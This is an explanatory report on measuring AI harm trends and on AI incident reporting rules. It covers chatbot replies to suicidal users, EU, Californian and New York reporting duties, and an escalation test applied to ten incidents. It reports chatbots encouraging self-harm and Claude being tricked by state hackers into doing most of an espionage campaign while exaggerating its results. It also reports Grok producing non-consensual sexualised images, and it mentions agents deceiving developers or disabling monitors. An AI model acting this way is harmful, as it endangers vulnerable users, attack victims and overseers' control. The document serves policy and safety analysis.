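OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the first figures on users in distress. It estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these percentages equal 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

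Some later accounts merge the two figures. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025), for example, includes suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%. Adding the two percentages would also be wrong, because some users show both kinds of signs.

OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can change such low percentages considerably, and that its detection system raises some false alarms. If the 0.15% were the raw share of users flagged, and the system wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 users who were not suicidal, a third of the flagged users would be false alarms.

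More importantly, the percentages measure how many users were in distress, not how many ChatGPT had harmed. Many of these people would have been suicidal anyway, and some may have received useful support. OpenAI also gave no percentages for earlier years, so nobody could tell from the disclosure whether the problem was growing.

### A question in four parts

Mengesha and colleagues designed a method for separating danger from growing use and tried it on this case. An analyst first writes a question with four parts.

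| Part | Meaning | In the chatbot study |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages the thoughts or acts, or does not discourage them |
| Timeframe | The periods to compare | The calendar years 2024 and 2025 |

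The risk event here is a bad reply rather than a death. A reply that urges someone to die and one that merely fails to object each add one to the count, so the method measures the number of bad replies but not their severity.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for each period, using the best available of four tiers of evidence. Tier 1 is direct measurement, such as crash reports that companies must file by law. Tier 2 combines partial sources, and Tier 3 asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts cannot agree, or if their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst moves to Tier 4 and abstains. The weakest estimate determines the confidence in the final result.

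Abstaining is common. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify three of the five questions they worked through. One of these was about wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, where the available figures ranged from a few documented cases a year to 60,000 searches by federal agencies.

If both estimates are good enough, the analyst divides harm by exposure and looks at which way each trend points.

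| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating: monitor closely | Escalating: respond urgently |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding: continue as before | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |

Suppose that suicidal users have 1 million conversations with chatbots in one year and receive harmful replies in 100,000 of them. The next year they have 3 million conversations and receive harmful replies in 200,000. Harm doubled and exposure tripled, so harm per exposure fell by a third, from 10% to 6.7%. The trajectory's label is Mitigating, even though 100,000 more conversations included harmful replies than the year before. Mengesha and colleagues therefore advise reading the label alongside the totals. They add that a full analysis would subtract any harm that chatbots prevent.

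### Cases in the news

The researchers started with databases of news reports, which should give a minimum for the true amount of harm. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found 2 incidents in 2024 that fully matched the question and 12 in 2025. Both 2024 incidents were suicides. The 2025 incidents were six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful replies, and three stories about many people or chatbots. The model also estimated how many instances of harm each incident contained, for a total of 2 in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

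Nearly all of the 2025 total comes from two AI Incident Database entries. *Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions* covers OpenAI's October disclosure, which counted users in distress regardless of how ChatGPT replied. *At Least 10,000 AI Chatbots, Including Jailbroken Models, Allegedly Promote Eating Disorders* counts chatbots rather than conversations, and only some of those chatbots promoted self-harm. Neither number gives a minimum count of harmful replies to suicidal Americans. If the yearly totals were read as such counts, they would mean that harm had grown at least 5,000-fold in a year.

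The individual cases, two in 2024 and six in 2025, are a better guide. But there are so few that the underlying rate could have done anything from halving to rising thirtyfold. The researchers don't infer a trend from a database if either period has fewer than three full matches, which rules out this comparison. They still cite the database totals as pointing in the same direction as their main estimate.

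The OECD's incident monitor returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor groups news articles in four-day windows, so later coverage of a death can appear as a new incident. It also merges separate events. For instance, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spark Concerns Over Teen Safety and Mental Health* (2025) combines a Texas mother's lawsuit with a general report on harmful chatbots.

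### Conversations that nobody reported

Most harmful replies never reach the news, so the main estimate combines other public figures (Tier 2). The exposure estimate starts with ChatGPT's worldwide weekly users, keeps the 18% who live in the United States, and scales up to include other chatbots. In January 2024, ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users and about 75% of chatbot web traffic, which gives 140 million × 18% / 75%, or about 34 million weekly chatbot users in the United States. By December 2025, the estimate was 243 million. Applying OpenAI's 0.15% to every week gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

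To estimate harm, they used OpenAI's test results on how often chatbots gave an undesired reply in these conversations. They put the share at 60% until July 2025. It fell to 20% in August and September, after OpenAI released GPT-5, and to 8% from October, after OpenAI updated that model. By this estimate, there were about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled. Harm per exposure fell from 60% to 33%, and the researchers classified the trajectory as Mitigating, with medium confidence. Even the exaggerated database total could not have changed this result, because 110,025 is less than 3% of 4 million.

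The weak point is the share of undesired replies. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by that share, so dividing harm by exposure gives back the share, averaged over the year. The fall in harm per exposure therefore depends almost entirely on the share falling from 60% to 20% to 8%.

OpenAI made the tests behind those percentages deliberately difficult and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high. The direction of the trend is more certain. When clinicians compared replies to hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. The study's drop from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%. If the true reduction was 52% and began in August, there were about 5 million harmful conversations in 2025, and harm per exposure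 fell by about 30% instead of 44%, which still counts as Mitigating.

The estimate also applies OpenAI's figures to every other company. Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot. Companion apps such as Character.AI have fewer users, but they are popular with teenagers, and most of the well-known deaths involved teenagers. If ChatGPT became safer, the national average could fall even while a companion app became more dangerous, so Mengesha and colleagues suggest studying teenagers and these apps separately.

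### What the probabilities mean

The researchers also simulated how errors in their estimates could change the classification. They assumed each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. For harm in 2025, this means a 95% chance the true number is between 2 million and 8 million. The simulation draws random values for all four estimates, classifies the result, and repeats this many times. The published weights are 58.6% for Mitigating, 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating.

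These weights are not simple probabilities, because the researchers move some weight to Unclassifiable to reflect disagreement about the direction of change. Under the same assumptions, harm per exposure falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14% and barely changes in the rest. The researchers subtract the 14% from the 82%, divide the resulting 68% or so between Mitigating and Escalating in the original proportions, and assign the remainder to Unclassifiable. The 58.6% figure therefore understates the chance that replies became safer, which is about 82% under the study's assumptions.

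Those assumptions are rough. The factors of two and 1.5 are the researchers' judgement. The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, but an error in the number of users would affect both and mostly cancel out, while an error in the share of undesired replies would not.

The method gives a firmer answer when someone has counted the harm directly. US companies had to report self-driving car crashes, and they reported 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The distance driven more than tripled, so crashes per mile fell by about 42%, and Mitigating received a weight of 91%.

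### Whether a trend survives biased reporting

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than the estimates behind them, because a stable bias cancels out when estimates are compared. Suppose the news covers 1% of cases every year. If the true number rises from 1,000 to 2,000, reported cases rise from 10 to 20, which correctly shows a doubling even though both counts are far too low. The trend can be wrong if the bias changes, as it did in the 2009 influenza pandemic, when laboratories changed whom they tested and this changed the measured fatality ratio.

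The share of chatbot cases that reach the news probably rose. A family discovers a chatbot's role only if somebody reads the conversations, and each lawsuit or news story gives other families a reason to look. The AI Incident Database's *Vulnerable chatbot users* includes a woman's death in 2025 that became public when her mother, a journalist, wrote about it.

Reporting delays make 2025 look better than it was. The AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* records that Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died in July 2025. Her mother sued OpenAI in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). The database search in the chatbot study allows three months for late reports, so an April 2026 count of 2025 cases would probably have missed hers. Growing attention has the opposite effect on the trend,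 and nobody has measured the size of either effect.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, lists growing dependence on AI among the slow harms that incident databases probably undercount. This undercounting would persist even if reporting never changed.

Abraham and colleagues tested whether trends in news reports match reality, using self-driving cars in California, where companies must report every collision within ten days. They compared these collision reports month by month with the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports, and found a correlation of only 0.12. When they sorted each month into a phase, such as "rapid expansion", the two sources agreed 15% of the time, against 10% expected by chance. This counts against relying on trends in news reports, though changes in news bias may not be the main reason for the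 mismatch. The database had at most four incidents in any month and often none, so chance alone could hide a real trend.

The main chatbot estimate avoids this problem because it does not use news reports, but it depends on OpenAI continuing to measure in the same way. OpenAI warns that changes to its definitions and tools may make later measurements not comparable with earlier ones. For example, a stricter definition of a good reply could make ChatGPT look more dangerous even if its replies have not changed.

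### How soon it could warn anyone

Working through a question takes only an hour or two, but an analyst who compares whole years has to wait for the second year to end. The database search also allows three months for late reports, so if harmful replies had started rising in January 2025, it could not have produced a result until April 2026, 15 months later.

The software can also compare quarters, which would cut the wait to six months, or months, which would cut it to four. But the procedure requires at least three matches in each period, and the 12 matches in 2025 average only three per quarter and one per month. The main estimate also had to wait until October 2025, because nobody outside OpenAI had the 0.15% figure or the test results before then.

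Yearly totals can also hide a change of direction. Applying the study's assumptions to single weeks gives these figures for the United States:

| Month | Weekly chatbot users | Conversations with suicidal users per week | Share with harmful replies | Harmful conversations per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34 million | 51,000 | 60% | 31,000 |
| July 2025 | About 160 million | 240,000 | 60% | 144,000 |
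| December 2025 | 243 million | 365,000 | 8% | 29,000 |

On these figures, harm peaked in the summer of 2025 and had returned to its January 2024 level by December. A warning in April 2026 that yearly harm had risen by a factor of 1.7 would have come about nine months after the peak. But the size of the fall is uncertain. If undesired replies fell by only 52%, there were still about 105,000 harmful conversations a week in December, more than three times as many as in January 2024.

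A chatbot's developer could find out much sooner because it has the conversations. Suppose it reviews a random sample of 1,000 conversations with suicidal users each week. If 8% contain harmful replies, chance will usually change the result by less than 2.4 percentage points from one week to the next. A rise to 12% would stand out within a week if reviewers applied the same standard each time. That is difficult, since the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

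## Incident reporting rules and the evidence they require

A developer that samples its chatbot's conversations could notice a rise in harmful replies within a week. Most reporting rules apply only to incidents above some level of severity, so the developer has to judge how severe the incident is before it knows whether it must tell anyone outside the company.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid, must report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) notes that providers of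 the most capable general-purpose models report separately, to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models. Two older rules make useful comparisons. The EU's DORA regulation covers IT failures at banks and other financial firms, and Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations sets out which outbreaks governments must report to WHO.

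| Rule | What must have happened | Deadline for the first report | Can it be incomplete? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident, or a breach of EU law that has harmed or is likely to harm people in several countries | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a breach across several countries | Yes | On paper, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
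| EU code of practice | Harms like those in the AI Act, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure | Yes, with updates at least every four weeks | Yes, but voluntary; the legal duty behind it is binding |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; or a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, the developer can amend it | Yes |
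| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | A short statement is enough | No, from January 1, 2027 |
| DORA | A break-in to a critical service, or a failure there that passes at least two numerical thresholds | 4 hours after rating it "major", and 24 hours after learning of it | Yes, with a fuller report within 72 hours | Yes |
| Health regulations, Annex 2 | One case of certain diseases, or an event that meets two of four criteria | 24 hours after assessing it | Yes, details follow | Yes |

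### Which AI rules apply now

The EU's duty to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems has begun, but it has almost nothing to apply to. The duty is in Article 73 of the AI Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives its starting date as August 2, 2026. A few days earlier, an amending law postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which include the test for whether a system is high-risk. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and the list of changes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* includes none to that article.

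Providers most likely have nothing to report under Article 73 until the test applies. It will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and policing, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Commission was due to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft.

The duty on providers of general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. A provider that follows the code of practice has not necessarily met this duty. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, only official EU standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission has not yet requested any for these models.

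California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date of New York's law. A developer of an advanced model who discovers an incident in December 2026 may therefore have to report it in California and the EU, but not yet in New York.

### When the clock starts

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, according to the text on CounselStack, a legal database. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore report an incident months after it happens and still meet the deadline.

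Accounts differ on when New York's 72-hour reporting period starts. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, write that it starts once the developer has determined that an incident occurred. CIO Dive, relaying the governor's announcement, reports that it starts when the developer learns of the incident. Under the first version, a developer has no deadline while it is still deciding whether an incident occurred, which rewards a slow investigation. Both accounts date from December 2025, before lawmakers finished amending the act.

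Under the AI Act, the time limit for reporting an incident starts on the day the provider, or the organisation using the system, becomes aware of it, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was a cause. For other incidents, it must report once there is a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link.

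The two-day limit for infrastructure is harder to apply because it covers only irreversible disruption. During a blackout, it may be unclear whether the damage will last. If engineers restore the power on the third day, the blackout may not have qualified as a serious incident, and a provider that reported on time may not have needed to.

### Rules that apply before anyone is hurt

The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announcement lists detecting risks early among the aims of Article 73. However, most of the Act's conditions for reporting an incident are met only after harm has occurred. The exceptions are breaches of the law, including those likely to harm people in several countries, but a provider may need a lawyer to recognise such a breach.

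SB 53 has a similar gap. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts as an incident only once it has led to harm such as death or injury, even though the thief could do enormous damage with them. Gomez and colleagues identify one condition in the law that does not require confirmed harm, which is a model using deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls. But this condition excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, and the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

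Under Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, a government must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus, or influenza of a subtype new to humans, whether or not the patient recovers or anyone else falls ill. For other outbreaks, officials ask whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. They notify WHO if the answer to at least two of these questions is yes.

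The short list works because a laboratory can identify these diseases and because one case is almost never harmless. One case of smallpox is reason enough to warn other countries. Few signs of trouble in AI are as clear. An agent that probes a network may be doing its job, and a responder usually can't tell without knowing the agent's task and permissions.

In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which includes incident definitions that do not depend on harm. It sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, and followed a summer in which agents from several developers broke into real companies. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside is affected.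 An agent making an unauthorised payment would be an example. If someone tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the resulting actions count as instructed, so the definition does not cover them.

The agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This includes earlier events than the usual meaning, in which harm almost happens. If an agent finds an unblocked route to the internet and does not use it, nobody has come close to harm, but the event could still be a near miss.

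Responders still have to decide which actions are "significant". The agencies advise organisations to set indicators, criteria and severity scores in advance, and they name what the agent did and how much it affected internal or outside systems as two factors in severity. But they leave the scores to future work. Until they publish some, each developer can set its own threshold, and two developers could give the same event very different scores. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) bulletin, sent two weeks later, lists other future work, such as updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents and clarifying who is responsible for what.

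The practices are voluntary, but *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing AI test environments. They could gain legal force indirectly because, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, the office running the RAISE Act may accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents.

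### Adding up small incidents

DORA gives financial firms numerical thresholds. As summarised by Gomez and colleagues, these include more than 100,000 clients or 10% of users affected, a duration of over 24 hours, two or more EU countries affected, and costs above €100,000. A bank can check most of these on the first day. Firms must also assess related incidents together if they share a root cause.

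Suppose a bank with two million clients has five short outages of its payment service in four months, all from the same software fault. Each affects a different 25,000 clients and costs €30,000. No single outage passes a threshold, but together they affect 125,000 clients and cost €150,000. Those totals pass two thresholds, so the bank must report the outages as one major incident.

SB 53 also sets numerical thresholds, but they are much higher. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These thresholds apply to a single incident, with no provision for adding related ones together. Such rules can therefore miss a fault that causes $100 million in damage on each of 20 occasions, even though the total is $2 billion.

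Pooling incidents requires someone to know that they share a cause. A bank can work this out for its own payment system. But when an AI model serves thousands of businesses, each business sees only its own failures, and the developer may be the only one able to connect them.

### Who finds out

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the US practices for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies do advise developers to coordinate with affected parties and to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But a developer that does neither breaks no rule, and an outside company can report an incident only if it knows about it. The victims that Anthropic contacted had not noticed its agents' break-ins.

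California's incident reports will not warn victims in time. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and the legislators and governor who receive them may see versions with trade secrets removed. The state will start publishing summaries in 2027. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to report, but a victim needs to hear within hours so that it can change its passwords. A separate duty to warn the affected company would meet that need without making the full report public.

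Penalties give developers only a modest reason to report on time. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, and in New York it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of its revenue.

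### An ambulance system on its first day

Imagine that on a Monday in January 2028, ambulance services in several EU cities install an update to the AI system that ranks their emergency calls. By evening, paramedics in one city have complained that callers with chest pain received low priority. One of those callers, a 71-year-old man, died after waiting 50 minutes. An engineer at the company that makes the system has to decide whether Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies.

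The engineer first needs to confirm that the system is high-risk. It is, because the list in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes systems that set priorities for dispatching emergency medical aid. The engineer then needs to check the call log, which should show whether the ranking came from the AI system or from a dispatcher who overrode it. Running the recorded call through the previous version would show whether the update changed the ranking.

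The company must report the death as soon as it suspects a causal link. The engineer does not need to know whether a faster ambulance would have saved the man, since doctors may take weeks to answer that and may never be sure. In any case, the report is due within ten days of Monday, when the ambulance service learned of the death, even if nobody told the company until Wednesday.

The company also has to preserve evidence. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Staff should therefore save the faulty version and its logs before they switch back to the previous version, but patients' safety is a reason to do both that evening.

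A first report could read: "One person died after a call was ranked low priority. We suspect the update is the cause. Other cities use the update too. We have restored the previous version and are checking all of Monday's calls." The Act allows an incomplete report like this, so the company would gain nothing by waiting to count the victims.

If the man survives without lasting harm, the fault is just as dangerous, but the company has no serious incident to report on Monday evening. It might have to report if the system had ranked callers with foreign accents lower, since that could breach laws against discrimination, but it would need more than an evening to establish this.

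A reportable event could take days to occur. Suppose the update gives 40 urgent calls a day too low a priority across all the cities, and 1 in 200 of these callers dies as a result. Leaving aside lesser injuries, the first death comes after five days on average, and the chance of a week without one is 0.995^280, or about 25%. If nobody repairs the fault and the company takes its full ten days to report the first death, an average of three people will have died before any authority hears of it.

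The company should repair its system, and it can do so without filing a report. An early report is most useful when the company does not understand the danger, or when other organisations are exposed to the same fault and need to act themselves.

### Early reports and late ones

As the first section showed, even a small chance of catastrophe can justify stopping a system. The threshold for reporting should be even lower, because a needless report usually does far less harm than a needless shutdown. An early report can also prevent a needless shutdown if it brings in people who can establish how far the problem extends. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations that fail to grasp an incident's scope may suspend far more than they need to.

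False alarms become a bigger problem as the number of reports grows. An authority that can examine 20 reports a week and receives 200 will leave 180 unread. If it cannot tell which ones matter, it has a 90% chance of missing the one serious case, even though the developer reported it on time. A rule that required reports only after harm had occurred might produce ten a week. The authority would read them all, but too late to prevent the harm they describe.

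Ebola responders in Beni had enough staff to check hundreds of alerts for each real case. Few authorities that receive AI incident reports could check every near miss at every developer. Developers can record minor near misses themselves, look for patterns, and report only the ones that share a cause or keep recurring.

For the most serious events, a short list like the one in Annex 2 is better than either a broad near-miss rule or a rule that applies only after harm occurs. The list could include an agent running commands on an outside organisation's computers without permission, the theft of an advanced model's weights, and an agent disabling the tools that monitor it. An engineer can often confirm such events from logs within hours, without estimating the damage, and they should be rare enough for someone to read every report. The EU's code of practice already has something close to this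 for stolen weights, treating the theft as a cybersecurity breach that signatories must report within five days.

Like OpenAI's planned triggers, such a list would fit past incidents better than new ones. The health regulations address this with the four questions about unlisted events. A government that does not yet know enough to answer them can still inform WHO and ask for advice. The company behind the ambulance software could have used a similar channel on the Monday, when nobody had died.

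## An escalation test tried on ten AI incidents

Most incident reports go to a single government, which may not be able to contain the incident alone. Gomez and colleagues, most of them at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, designed a test for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. To build it, they studied how fields such as nuclear safety, aviation and public health sort incidents, drew up 27 candidate features, and condensed them into eight criteria. They then tried the test on ten incidents.

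### Eight criteria and three outcomes

An assessor takes the criteria in order.

| Criterion | Question | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help to cause the incident? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, such as military use? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? | If so, escalate at once |
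| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? | If so, assess them together from here on |
| 5. Severity | Has a recognised type of harm reached level 4 or 5 on MIT's scale? | If so, escalate if criterion 6 is also met |
| 6. Spread | Does containing the incident take more than one country? | Escalate at level 4 or 5, otherwise alert |
| 7. Irreversibility | Would permanent damage in one country affect others? | A reason to escalate |
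| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share? | If so, alert; if not, discard |

"Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response. "Alert" means other governments or developers should receive information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. A discarded incident can still be serious for the country where it happened.

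The study's two versions differ on the later criteria. In the shorter one, an incident that gets past criterion 3 escalates only if the harm has reached level 4 and containing it takes several countries. In the longer one, spread across borders is also enough by itself, as is irreversible damage with effects abroad. A level 3 incident that is spreading abroad would therefore be an alert under the shorter version and an escalation under the longer one.

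For criterion 7, the assessor works through the four layers of recovery listed in the first section, from containing the incident to restoring the state of society. A single yes-or-no answer about reversibility would hide the differences between these layers. For example, if someone plants false material in a model's training data, the developer can contain the incident by blocking the source. But the model has already absorbed the material, and only retraining will remove it. Even after retraining, people may not trust the model's output.

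If nobody yet knows whether the harm is reversible, the assessor starts with a high provisional rating. Gomez and colleagues take this reasoning from environmental economics, where Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that delaying an irreversible step has value because better information may arrive in the meantime. A responder can lower a rating tomorrow but may not be able to make up for a day of inaction. But in the first hours, almost every incident has some layer that nobody can vouch for, so a strict assessor would start nearly all of them with a high rating.

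### The ten results

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1. State-sponsored cyber-espionage with AI | Escalate |
| 2. Non-consensual deepfakes, taken together | Escalate |
| 3. Exposed database of a platform for AI agents (Moltbook) | Alert |
| 4. Psychological harm from talking to chatbots | Escalate |
| 5. Strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent | Alert |
| 6. Alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard |
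| 7. Military targeting with AI | Discard |
| 8. Failure to pass on a credible warning | Discard |
| 9. Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
| 10. Poisoning of model data by multiple agents | Escalate |

The espionage case escalated at criterion 3, and the military case dropped out at criterion 2. The last two escalated because of a shared pattern, cross-border spread and irreversible damage. The developer may have nothing to assess in influence campaigns like the ninth case. Gomez and Machado note that some of these campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence services and journalists detected them.

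Weapons assistance and loss of control are both grounds for immediate escalation, yet the ricin case was discarded and the loss-of-control case ended as an alert. An assessor therefore can't judge an incident by its subject, but has to decide whether the model actually helped the plotter or the developer actually lost control, and those facts can take the longest to establish.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

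In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software. It spent the next ten days working out how severe and extensive the activity was. Meanwhile, it banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic made the activity public two months after detecting it, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

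By then Anthropic had concluded that a group working for the Chinese state had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless alone. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it.

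Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. The true number could be higher, because Anthropic could see what the hackers did with Claude but not what they did elsewhere. A count based on Claude's own reports would have been too high, because Claude often exaggerated to the hackers, claiming to have passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. Investigators who use an AI agent's logs to measure the damage need to check the agent's claims against the victims' systems.

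Banning the accounts stopped the hackers from using Claude through them but did not contain the incident. Anthropic found signs that the hackers had handed lasting access to other teams, so the victims still had to find and close the back doors. The targets were in several countries, which is a good reason for an international response.

The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its announcement. It had written that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack, when it should have written thousands of requests, often several per second. Anyone who judged the attack's speed from the first version could have overestimated it by a factor of hundreds. The correction did not change the number of targets or confirmed break-ins.

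Gomez and colleagues count this incident as an immediate escalation, presumably as a loss of developer control, since it involved neither weapons assistance nor stolen weights. That reading is generous, because if tricking a model past its safeguards counts as loss of control, criterion 3 would apply to every successful trick, however trivial the result. Nobody outside Anthropic can work out when the test would first have triggered. On the first day the company had detected only "suspicious activity", which might have met none of the criteria, and it has not said on which of the ten days it identified the targets or recognised a state-sponsored group.

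### Counting Grok's images while Grok was still making them

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began replying to other people's photos and asking Grok to undress the person or put them in a bikini. Grok complied and posted the results publicly. Interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

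The earliest estimate of the scale came that same day in Copyleaks' *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025). Staff at the company, which sells software for detecting AI-made images, briefly browsed Grok's public photos and found about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) analysed a sample of 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1 with the help of an AI model and found that 53% showed someone wearing very little. This gave the share of such images but not their total number. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reported the first large hourly figure, from deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh.

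Two estimates of the total appeared on January 22, two weeks after X first restricted the feature. For *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) obtained a count of Grok's posts from an analytics company and used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 images.

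| Published | Source | Sexualised images per hour |
|---|---|---|
| December 31 | Copyleaks | 60 |
| January 7 | Oh | 6,700, averaged over one day (January 5 to 6) |
| January 22 | Conger and colleagues | 8,300, averaged over nine days (women only) |
| January 22 | CCDH | 11,400, averaged over 11 days |

Gomez and colleagues describe 6,700 an hour as the peak rate of non-consensual images and attribute it to AI Forensics, the group that published Bouchaud's work. The figure is Oh's average for one day, and it counts images that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, whether or not the person had agreed. The peak was probably much higher, since both later estimates give a higher average over a longer period. Oh also found that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. If that was true on the same day, Oh's data contained about 7,900 images an hour in total. Conger and colleagues counted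 an average of about 20,000 an hour, so Oh had probably seen only part of the output.

Copyleaks' estimate was low even for December. In the nine days before Musk's post, Grok published 311,762 images, or about 1,440 an hour. If 53% showed people wearing very little, that is about 760 such images an hour, more than 12 times Copyleaks' figure. Copyleaks' narrower definition explains some of the difference, but people who browse a fast stream of images by hand will also miss most of them.

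### What a sample can and cannot settle

CCDH multiplied the shares in its sample by the total number of images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts:

12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million sexualised images

101 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000 sexualised images of children

Because the random sample is so large, the first estimate has a sampling error of only about 30,000 either way. The second is based on 101 images, so its 95% interval is proportionally wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000. Responders could have drawn such a sample within days of the first reports and had a useful estimate while Grok was still making the images.

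The definition of "sexualised" affected the estimates much more than chance did, so a larger sample would not have reduced the gap between them. Conger and colleagues found that at least 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised. Their estimate was deliberately conservative and covered only images of women. CCDH's estimate was 65%, but it included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear.

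Percentages of images showing children are also easy to misread. Bouchaud reported that 2% of the images, about 400, showed people who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30, or 0.15% of the whole sample, in which a girl or young woman was wearing very little.

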